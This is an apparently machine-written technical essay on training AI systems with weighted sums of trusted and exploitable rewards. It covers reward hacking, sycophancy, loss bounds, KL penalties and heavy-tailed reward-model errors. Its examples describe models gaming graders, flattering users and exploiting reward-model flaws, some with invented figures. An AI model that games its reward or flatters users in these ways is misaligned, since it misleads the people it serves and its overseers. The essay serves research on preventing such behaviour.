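# Weighted sums of a trusted and an exploitable objective: when the trusted part fails to protect behaviour

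## Background: mixed rewards and what it means to protect behaviour

Developers often train AI systems on a weighted sum of rewards. They score each thing the system does in several ways, multiply each score by a fixed weight, and train the system to maximise the total. Some of the scores may deserve trust, such as a check that the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Others, such as a prediction of how much a user will like the answer, give useful guidance on ordinary behaviour but also rise when the system does things its developers do not want. A system trained on the correctness check alone might behave well. If developers add predicted approval to the sum, whether the system still behaves well depends on the weights, what the system can do, and what counts as behaving well.

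### Reinforcement learning and reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system follows a policy, a rule (possibly random) for what to do in each situation. A reward function gives a numerical score to what it does, and a training algorithm changes the policy to increase its expected reward, the average it earns over many trials. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes it learns to heat when the room is cold and stop when it is warm, without anyone programming that rule.

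For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over possible answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes one way to adjust this policy. Each training step drew 16 answers from the current model to each of 32 questions. The algorithm scored every answer and compared the score with the average for that question, then made above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. The update depends only on the scores, so it doesn't favour a careful answer over a lucky guess that earns the same score.

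A thermostat's reward is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for good advice or a good summary. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the reward from people's judgements instead. In Lambert's account it has three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Finally they run reinforcement learning on the first model with that score as the reward. The usual way to fit the reward model assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends on the two scores r(A) and r(B) as follows:

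P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

With a one-point lead, about 73% of judgements should then favour A, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change these percentages, so comparisons alone can show which answer is better but not whether either is good enough.

### Why developers add rewards together

No single score covers everything developers want from an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when choosing reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published specification of model behaviour, and liked by users. According to OpenAI, the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the trained model's behaviour.

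*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sorts the sources of reward signals into trained reward models, fixed rules (such as checking whether the final answer matches the known one) and language models acting as judges. Even a rule-based reward is often already a sum, with one term for correctness and another for putting the answer in a format that lets a program find it.

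Developers also add terms to fix faults they notice. An early version of DeepSeek's model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the company added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance in exchange for readable text. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) describes a model trained on three terms to answer clinical questions. The reward gives weight 0.6 to an automated judge's score, 0.3 to the overlap between the medical concepts in the model's answer and those in a reference answer, and 0.1 to a consistency term. The consistency term is there because without it the model learned to exploit padding and repetition early in training. Many developers also subtract a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

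### Trusted and exploitable objectives

The padding is a small instance of reward hacking, which means raising a measured reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, what the reward was meant to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five practical research problems and illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded in proportion to the bleach it uses, which normally goes along with cleaning, can pour bleach down the drain. The bleach example is a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracked a goal well stops tracking it once somebody optimises the measure hard.

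In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the reward that training uses, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when training systematically moves probability towards answers that score high on r̃ but worse on r*.

A trusted objective, T, is a score whose high values are believed to mean good behaviour even when a system is trained hard to raise it. An exploitable objective, E, is a score that is useful on ordinary behaviour but can also be raised by unwanted behaviour. Two scores can agree on nearly every answer the current model gives and still differ in what happens when a system is trained hard to raise them.

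Objectives can be trusted to different degrees. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks wherever possible because they resist manipulation, and DeepSeek later kept learned reward models out of the reasoning part of R1's training after seeing that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large runs. The safety score in *DeepSeek-R1*, an apparent candidate for T, is itself a learned model, fitted to 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, so it could have blind spots like any other reward model. Rule-based checks can also be flawed. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final answer also rewards a guess with made-up reasoning. Calling an objective trusted therefore means assuming, without certainty, that it will resist exploitation on a particular task and for a particular amount of training. The developers of the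 clinical model, for example, suppose that concept overlap is harder to game than a learned reward model, but leave that hypothesis for later work to test.

For example, a medical assistant might be rewarded for both accuracy as judged by clinicians (T) and patient approval (E). Approval is informative, since patients notice when an answer is curt or misses the question, but it also depends on other things. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 30 lay participants rated their satisfaction with answers to real patient messages on a five-point scale. They gave AI answers 3.96 on average and clinicians' answers 3.05, but their satisfaction with the AI answers did not match clinicians' ratings. It was highest for cardiology questions, while clinicians rated quality highest for endocrinology. (The participants had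 not sent the messages themselves, so their ratings only approximate patient approval.) In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants found even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and satisfying as doctors' answers. This is more worrying, because approval cannot penalise errors that people do not recognise.

One easy way to win approval is sycophancy, which *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* defines as output that affirms users' stated beliefs whether or not they are correct. *When helpfulness backfires* addresses the danger in medicine of models that do what a user asks at the expense of accurate information.

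### The weighted sum, and why it might be safe

With one trusted and one exploitable objective, the training target is

(1−w)T + wE

where w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Any sum aT + bE with positive a and b comes to the same thing, because dividing it by a + b leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives w = b/(a + b). Equal weights mean w = 1/2. In the clinical model above, if one regards concept overlap as trusted and the judge as exploitable and ignores the small third term, the weights of 0.3 and 0.6 give w = 2/3.

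A training objective can also be a weighted sum without being written as one. *DeepSeek-R1* assigns each general query to either a safety set or a helpfulness set and scores the answer with only the matching reward model. Averaged over training, the objective is still a sum of the two rewards, weighted by the share of queries in each set.

Such a sum might seem safe because accuracy contributes to it as long as w is below 1. A false but pleasing answer raises the approval term but lowers the accuracy term. Training should therefore increase approval only in ways that don't reduce accuracy, such as by making the tone kinder. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a combination of rewards, for example their average or minimum, may be harder to hack than a single reward, but warned that some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards in a correlated way. OpenAI used similar reasoning to explain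 why an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. It said the combined changes had weakened a primary reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check".

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, takes the opposite view, that each additional reward component gives the policy something new to exploit. The two views can be reconciled because they assume different starting points. Adding an accuracy term when training on approval alone penalizes lying, whereas adding an approval term when training on accuracy alone rewards it. The claim to be tested is that, in the second case, a positive weight on T is enough to keep E in check, so that the mixture preserves the behaviour T would have secured alone.

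### Three things that protection can mean

"Keeps" can mean at least three things here, and the medical assistant example shows how they differ. Suppose half of the assistant's questions are routine and half come from patients who have stated a mistaken belief about their illness. Training can lead to any of four policies. The plain policy corrects every mistake and states every caveat. The gentle policy drops a few caveats to make the answer easier to accept. The agreeable policy is as accurate as the plain one on routine questions but often leaves the patient's mistake uncorrected. The flattering policy gives all patients the answer they hope for. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the figures are invented.

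| Policy | Accuracy, routine questions | Accuracy, mistaken belief | Average accuracy (T) | Approval (E) | Has the highest sum when w is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96 | 84 | 90 | 60 | 0 to 0.29 |
| Gentle | 90 | 80 | 85 | 72 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| Agreeable | 96 | 50 | 73 | 90 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Flattering | 70 | 20 | 45 | 95 | 0.85 to 1 |

In terms of average accuracy, the most demanding reading is that the best policy for T must remain the best policy for the sum. Only the plain policy in the table qualifies. Because this condition concerns rankings, it can fail even when little accuracy is lost. A hospital might be quite happy with the gentle policy, which scores five points lower than the plain policy on accuracy but twelve points higher on approval.

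A hospital is more likely to ask for a floor, a minimum accuracy that training must preserve, such as 70. If the floor applies to average accuracy, the plain, gentle and agreeable policies all pass. If it applies to every case, the agreeable policy fails, because its accuracy falls to 50 for patients with a mistaken belief, who most need correction. With equal weights, maximizing the sum selects this same policy, which scores 81.5 against 75 for the plain one.

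Keeping the best policy for T does not guarantee that every case meets the floor either. If the assistant also received questions about a rare disease, and even the plain policy, trained on accuracy alone, scored only 40 on them, those patients would get answers below the floor even though the mixture did no worse than the plain policy.

Research on safe reinforcement learning also distinguishes averages from single cases. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers requirements ranging from a limit on expected total cost, through a cap on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, to limits that must hold with probability 1. For language models, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls a model "expected safe" if its average cost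 is at most zero and "critically safe" if the cost is at most zero for every prompt and answer. In its example, the answers to two prompts cost −10 and 5, so the average of −2.5 passes even though the second answer is unsafe. The paper calls this "safety compensation", and one of the starting models had an acceptable average while nearly half of its answers were unsafe.

Developers have still mostly settled for the average, largely because it is easier to train for. *Safe RLHF* (2023) starts with a requirement on every response, notes that this is hard to guarantee, and restates it as a requirement on the average cost. An average cost has the same mathematical form as an average reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle both together. By contrast, Peng and colleagues describe the search for a critically safe model as "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)".

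Either kind of floor also needs a score with a meaningful zero, and a reward model fitted only to comparisons does not have one. Peng and colleagues describe the usual remedy, in which annotators label each answer safe or unsafe as well as comparing it with another. The boundary between the two labels then becomes the zero of the fitted cost.

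## How much of the trusted objective a weighted sum can lose

As long as the trusted objective T has a positive weight, a policy that maximises the weighted sum can lose only a limited amount of T. The limit depends on the weight and on how far the system can raise the exploitable objective E, so it can be anything from strict to too loose to protect behaviour.

### The basic bound

Write T(π) and E(π) for the average scores that a policy π earns. Let π_T be a policy that maximises T alone and π_w one that maximises the weighted sum. Because π_w maximises the sum, its total is at least as high as the total for π_T:

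(1−w)T(π_w) + wE(π_w) ≥ (1−w)T(π_T) + wE(π_T)

Collecting the T terms on one side and the E terms on the other, and dividing by 1−w, gives

T(π_T) − T(π_w) ≤ w/(1−w) × (E(π_w) − E(π_T))

The left side is the amount of T lost by training on the mixture, and the right side is the amount of E gained, multiplied by w/(1−w). At w = 0.1 this factor is 1/9, so a policy must gain at least nine points of E for every point of T it loses. At equal weights it must gain at least one point of E for every point of T, and at w = 0.9 a gain of one point of E can offset a loss of up to nine points of T.

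The same algebra works for any two policies. If one policy's total is at least as high as another's, its T can be lower by at most the exchange rate times its advantage in E.

The bound can be loose, as in the medical assistant example. With equal weights, the agreeable policy wins with 30 points more approval than the plain policy, so the bound allows a loss of up to 30 points of average accuracy. The actual loss is 17 points. The bound is exact only where two policies tie. The plain and gentle policies tie at w = 5/17 (about 0.29), where the exchange rate is 5/12, because the gentle policy has 5 points less accuracy and 12 points more approval than the plain one.

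E can also rise a long way without lowering T. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on an automated judge's check of the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt only adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's task was to identify defects, and its precision at that stayed the same.

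### Choosing a safe weight

Suppose the highest and lowest possible values of E differ by B. No policy can then gain more than B, and the loss of T is at most wB/(1−w). To keep the loss within some tolerance δ, it is enough to choose

w ≤ δ/(B+δ)

If the hospital wants average accuracy to stay above 70 and the plain policy scores 90, then δ is 20. Approval runs from 0 to 100, so B is 100 and the safe weight is 20/120, or about 0.17. If the hospital somehow knew the plain policy earns 60 for approval and no policy earns more than 95, it could replace B with the difference, 35, and raise the safe weight to 0.36. In fact, average accuracy stays above 70 until w reaches about 0.85. The formula gives a much lower limit because it has to hold even for a policy nobody has seen, one that collects all the available approval and gives up as much accuracy as the exchange rate permits.

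This guarantee covers only the average. At equal weights, the agreeable policy lowers accuracy by 34 points for patients with a mistaken belief, which is more than the average loss of 30 points that the bound allows. A case-by-case version holds if the system can choose its answer to each prompt independently. Maximising the average sum then means maximising the sum on every prompt, so the bound applies to each prompt, using the approval gained on that prompt. A real model's behaviour on one prompt carries over to others, so developers cannot rely on the case-by-case bound.

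A small enough weight can also keep the best policy for T exactly. Suppose there are finitely many policies and the best one beats all the others on T by at least Δ. Choosing any other policy would lose at least Δ, but the maximiser of the sum can lose at most wB/(1−w). If

w < Δ/(B+Δ)

the second number is smaller than the first, and only the best policy for T can win. In the medical example Δ is 5, and with 35 in place of B the formula gives 0.125, again below the point (0.29) where the plain policy actually stops winning. Allowing random mixtures of the policies doesn't upset the result, since the total for a mixture is an average of the totals for its parts and cannot exceed the best of them.

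If several policies tie for the best T, a weight this small selects the one with the highest E. This is a lexicographic ordering, in which the second objective matters only when policies tie on the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that trains for such an ordering directly instead of looking for a weight that produces it. The algorithm treats actions as tied if their values differ by less than a tolerance, and the proof that it converges exactly requires this tolerance to be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. The paper acknowledges that in general nobody can determine this gap in advance, which is also true of Δ.

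Δ is also likely to be tiny. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, and E runs from 0 to 1. Two policies that differ in a single answer differ by 0.0001 in average accuracy, so the formula allows a weight of only about 0.0001. Working question by question allows a much larger weight. A right answer scores a full point more than a wrong one, so any weight below 1/2 keeps the right answer ranked above the wrong one, provided the system can reliably produce it.

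The trusted part of a weighted sum often can't protect behaviour on hard questions. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability ρ and earns nothing on E, while some easy behaviour always earns one point on E and never solves the problem. With weight w on E, the attempt scores (1−w)ρ on average and the easy behaviour scores w, so the attempt scores higher only if ρ exceeds w/(1−w). At w = 0.1, the easy behaviour maximises the sum on every question where an honest attempt has less than a 1/9 chance of success. The loss on each such question is less than 1/9, as the bound requires, but the losses are all on the hardest questions.

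### Large gains and stronger search

Both formulas need a finite B. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural maximum. If exploits can raise E without limit while T stays within a fixed range, no positive weight is safe, because for any w above zero some exploit earns enough E to outweigh everything T can offer. Developers can restore a finite B by bounding the reward before they add it. (How often very large errors occur also matters, particularly when the trusted term is a KL penalty and the errors are heavy-tailed.)

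The outcome can change even if the weight doesn't. For example, let w = 0.1, and suppose honest work earns T = 1 and E = 0.6. An exploit earns only T = 0.2, but its E depends on how good an exploit the system has found.

| Behaviour | T | E | 0.9T + 0.1E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Weak exploit | 0.2 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Exploit at the tipping point | 0.2 | 7.8 | 0.96 |
| Strong exploit | 0.2 | 10 | 1.18 |

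The exploit gives up 0.8 of T, so at an exchange rate of 1/9 it needs 7.2 extra points of E to break even. It therefore beats honest work only if it earns more than 0.6 + 7.2 = 7.8 points of E. Developers who tried the mixture on a small model and saw exploits worth at most 3 might reasonably conclude that a weight of 0.1 on E was safe, but a larger model or a longer run might find an exploit worth 10. If E could never exceed 1, the exploit's total could never exceed 0.28, and honest work would win however hard the system searched.

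Wahi separates the behaviour a method could in principle produce from the behaviour a particular optimiser finds within its budget. The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which a system draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. If one answer in 10,000 contains the exploit, a batch of 100 draws has about a 1% chance of including it, and a batch of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. In the safe-weight formulas, B therefore has to cover everything the system might do under full training, and the range of E seen in early tests may be far too small.

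### When training misses the maximiser

The bound applies to the policy that maximises the sum, but training may not reach that policy. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with two rewards that were each 0 or 1. The trusted reward was 1 if the final answer was correct. The exploitable reward imitated a flaw in a grader and was 1 if the final answer was a negative number. Only about 5% of the problems had negative correct answers.

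At every weight tried on the flawed reward, from 0.1 to 0.5, the model ended up giving negative answers nearly 100% of the time. Its average correctness reward fell to 0.02–0.03, compared with 0.31 when trained on correctness alone. At w = 0.1 the bound allows a loss of at most about 0.11, but the actual loss was about 0.28.

The bound still holds, because the trained policy did not maximise the sum. The model trained on correctness (T) alone gave negative answers about 4% of the time, so its total on the mixed objective is roughly 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.28. The model trained on the mixture scores about 0.12, less than half as much. Li and colleagues trace the failure to a normalising step in the training algorithm, which can erase the weight's effect on hard prompts.

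The bound can allow for imperfect training. If the total for the final policy falls short of the maximum by ε, the loss of T is at most

(w × gain in E + ε)/(1−w)

In this experiment ε was at least 0.16, so the shortfall in optimisation contributed more to the loss than the term that the weight w controls. Lowering w shrinks that term but does not directly reduce ε.

### Why almost every mixture ranks some policies wrongly

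A training run passes through many policies before it gets near a maximiser, so it also matters whether T can fall while the sum rises. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this for any pair of rewards. It calls a pair hackable on a set of policies if moving from one policy in the set to another can raise the first reward and lower the second. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically, and a reward is trivial if every policy earns the same average.

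One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the owner's values and the robot's reward are an unhackable pair. When one set of clean rooms earns more reward than another, it earns at least 1 more. The kitchen can offset at most 1 of that difference, so the owner values the higher-reward set at least as much as the other.

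The robot's reward and the owner's become a hackable pair once policies can choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans the bedroom half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first earns 0.5 on the robot's reward and the second earns 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1.

The general result relies on average reward being linear in visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the average number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less if training discounts future rewards. The policy's average total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the visit count times the reward. For a language model that earns one reward per answer, each visit count is the probability of a particular prompt and answer occurring together.

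Each reward then corresponds to the direction in the space of visit counts in which it rises fastest. If all of a policy's probabilities can be changed slightly, its visit counts can move a little way in every direction that the environment allows. Unless the two rewards point the same way, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, over all stochastic policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly deterministic, does not help, because their visit counts can still move slightly in all of these directions.

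If T is one reward and the weighted sum is the other, the two can be equivalent over all stochastic policies only if E(π) = kT(π) + c for some constants k and c, which means that E adds no information about a policy beyond what T gives. A useful E does add information, so T and the weighted sum are a hackable pair for any w strictly between 0 and 1, however small w is.

A smaller weight makes the misrankings less serious. By the two-policy version of the bound, a change that raises the sum can lower T by at most wB/(1−w), so if the weight is at most δ/(B+δ), no misranking can lower T by more than δ. Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing their definition in a similar way, by ignoring disagreements below some size.

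A weighted sum can also rank the best policy first but put the policies below it in the wrong order. Suppose the exploit in the earlier example has E = 5, and add a mediocre answer with T = 0.5 and E = 0.1. The totals are 0.96 for honest work, 0.68 for the exploit and 0.46 for the mediocre answer. Honest work still has the highest T and the highest total. But a system that gives mediocre answers and cannot yet do honest work raises its total by switching to the exploit, which lowers T from 0.5 to 0.2.

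The situation is better with finitely many policies. In their second theorem, Skalse and colleagues stated that for any reward, and any finite set of policies that do not all have the same visit counts, some other non-trivial reward is unhackable with the first but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line.

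The simplest exception to the original statement is a set of two policies, since two points always lie on a line. Two non-trivial rewards must rank the two policies either the same way or in opposite ways. The same holds for a set of random mixtures of honest work and a single exploit. Using the exploit less always raises T, but it raises the sum if the exploit's E is below 7.8 and lowers it if E is above 7.8. The correction is minor, as the 2026 paper notes, and does not affect the first theorem, which the paper proves again by a different method.

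All this shows only that a harmful change exists somewhere, and training might never find it. Skalse and colleagues accept this, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts excellent behaviour that scores badly on the proxy. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would be an example, and nobody expects training to produce one. They chose this strict definition because researchers cannot yet predict which policies an optimiser will pass through, and because better optimisation can suddenly produce a new kind of behaviour.

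The theorem can't be used to predict what a training run will do, but it does show that a positive weight on T is not enough to make every increase in the sum safe. Whether training finds a harmful change depends largely on how easy the exploit is compared with the intended behaviour. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, putting a minus sign in front of an answer was far easier than solving the problem.

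### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The theorem makes an exception for trivial rewards, which change no rankings when added to T. Some trivial rewards can still help a system learn. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described a broad family of them, now known as potential-based reward shaping.

Shaping means adding rewards for progress when the real reward comes too late or too rarely to learn from easily. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a row of positions that leads to a goal. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point, and the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever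 than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when the agent they were training to ride a bicycle went round in circles near its starting point.

The remedy is to give each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising it is, and to add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, the amount by which rewards shrink with each step into the future (1 if they don't). If the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1, a move forward still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now costs 3 extra. A round trip loses 2 points, just as it did before the designer added anything.

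Over a whole run, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so only the potential of the starting state remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states as a lemma that shaping lowers the average return of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. The differences between policies do not change, so the best policy stays the best and, as Klassen points out, near-optimal policies stay exactly as close to the optimum. In the loss bound, the gain in E is zero, so the loss of T is zero for every weight below 1.

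*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. A poor potential can still lead the system to explore in unhelpful directions, which may slow training. Ng and colleagues also showed that, if designers know nothing more about the environment, any added reward that does not have the form of F (apart from rescaling the original reward) may change which policy is best.

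In runs that never end, discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero if the potential is bounded. In runs that end, the potential of every final state must be zero. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to the software that controls a language-model agent, proves a version of the theorem under this condition. It also shows that bonuses for particular patterns of action can change the best policy. Its experiments use only the quality of the finished task as the reward.

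For a language model, the condition on final states keeps an exploitable reward out. If developers set the potential of each finished answer equal to its predicted approval, the intermediate terms would cancel but the approval of the finished answer would remain, so the added reward would be E again. If the final potential is zero, developers can still use predicted approval to guide the model while it is writing, but approval has no effect on which finished answer earns the most. A kind answer and a curt one that are equally accurate would still be tied.

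## When the trusted term is closeness to a reference model

In RLHF the trusted term is often not a score for the answer itself but the KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, which developers trust to behave acceptably. Training then maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

where a learned reward model supplies the reward and β is a positive number. This is another weighted sum. If T is minus the divergence and E is the learned reward, then w = 1/(1+β), so β = 0.1 means that w is about 0.91.

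The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the penalty in the usual RLHF training loop, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes it as the mainstream way to restrain the policy. The reward model has been trained on a limited range of answers, often ones like the reference model's, and its scores are most reliable in that range. Staying close to the reference model should therefore keep the reward accurate as well as the behaviour acceptable. But closeness is only a proxy for good behaviour, and a policy can be very close to the reference model on average while still doing something terrible in one answer out of a thousand.

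### What KL divergence measures

For one prompt, the KL divergence of a trained model π from a reference model π_ref is

D(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Each answer contributes the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made it, weighted by how often the trained model gives it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the reference model gives some kind of answer 1% of the time and the trained model gives it 50% of the time, with everything else scaled down in proportion, the divergence is about 1.6 nats. It is zero for identical models and infinite if the trained model ever gives an answer that the reference model never would.

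The measure is asymmetric. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the measure strongly penalises new behaviour but does not force the trained model to keep doing everything the reference model does. Suppose the reference model adds a safety warning to half of its answers. A trained model that never adds one, but otherwise behaves the same, is only 0.69 nats away.

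A small divergence does protect averages. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is D nats, the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ between the two models by at most √(D/2). At 0.02 nats, average accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which is no protection. Published experiments have reached divergences well above 2 nats.

### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

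For a prompt x and a reward r(x,y), the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, one can rewrite the objective. For any policy π, the penalised reward on the prompt equals β log Z(x) − β D(π‖π*). The first part is the same for every policy, and the second is highest when π = π*, where the divergence is zero.

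In the following invented example, the reference model almost always gives one of two correct answers, but one time in a thousand it gives an answer that exploits the reward model. The last three columns show how often the best policy gives each answer.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1 | 70% | 57% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Correct, warm | 2 | 29.9% | 40% | 31% | 0.2% |
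| Exploit | 8 | 0.1% | 3% | 42% | 99.8% |

At β = 2 the penalty works as intended, and training mostly moves probability from the plain answer to the warm one. At β = 0.5 the exploit dominates the outputs. An answer with reference probability q becomes common once its reward exceeds that of ordinary answers by about β log(1/q). This required margin is 6.9β for a one-in-a-thousand exploit and only twice that, 13.8β, for a one-in-a-million exploit. Rarity therefore protects against an exploit only if the exploit's reward is not too large.

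The penalty offers even less protection against exploits that the reference model is already likely to produce. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that if the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy is exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), which depends only on their rewards, r₁ and r₂, and on β. If the reward model scores the worse output higher, the best policy therefore makes that output more likely at every β.

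### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether controlling the KL divergence is enough to get good results from a flawed reward. They write the proxy reward as a sum:

proxy reward = true utility + error

The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare when the reference model generates the answers. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that exp(sx) × P(error > x) grows without limit for every positive s. Power laws such as x^−2 are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

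Suppose first that utility and error are independent and that each is standard normal under the reference model. The factor exp(reward/β) then splits into exp(utility/β) × exp(error/β), so the best policy shifts utility as it would if there were no error. Average utility and average error each rise by 1/β. At β = 0.5, average reward rises by 4 points, of which 2 come from utility, and the divergence from the reference model is 4 nats. Error inflates the reward, but average utility keeps rising as β falls. Kwa and colleagues state the general result that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero.

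With heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn an enormous reward at almost no KL cost. Suppose the probability of an error above t is t^−2. For t = 10^6 this is 10^−12, so the reference model almost never produces such an error. Now change the policy so that it gives answers from this tail with probability 0.001, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. The divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001/10^−12) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

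(leaving out a negligible 10^−12 in the second term). Each answer from the tail has an error of at least a million, so the change adds at least about 1,000 to the expected reward.

A larger β does not solve the problem. β would have to exceed about 50,000 before this particular change lowered the objective, but the policy could instead move a probability of one in a million onto errors above 10^9, which adds at least about 1,000 to the reward and only about 0.00003 nats to the KL divergence. The proof in the paper follows the same pattern. Moving probability c/t onto errors above t adds about c or more to the reward, and at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(error > t)) to the divergence. For a heavy-tailed error, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the added divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. For an error with an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and adding 1,000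 to the reward adds roughly 1,000 nats to the divergence.

In the formula for the best policy, Z(x) is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists. The general bound on the loss of T still holds, but it limits the divergence to 1/β times the gain in reward, and that gain has no limit.

Kwa and colleagues also show that the result for reward distributions applies to language models. Adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any reweighting of the finished texts, there is a policy that produces it.

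If true utility is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's as the divergence approaches zero. Training therefore yields no gain in utility, even though the huge rewards make it look very successful. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart". The trusted term would still keep average utility above a floor, since 999 answers in 1,000 are what the reference model would have given. But it might not keep every answer above a floor, because the argument doesn't limit how bad the remaining answer can be.

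The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, in which case utility might grow too. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed level, as some RLHF systems do by adjusting β. A policy at that level can still raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme. To keep its divergence fixed, it must then either exploit less often or use less of the divergence to improve ordinary answers. Once rewards are very large, giving up quality reduces reward much less than exploiting less often does.

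### How heavy are the tails in practice?

Kwa and colleagues checked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a less realistic reference than a chat model.

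Sampling reveals little about very rare events, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, whereas in the power-law example 0.02 nats was enough to gain 1,000 points.

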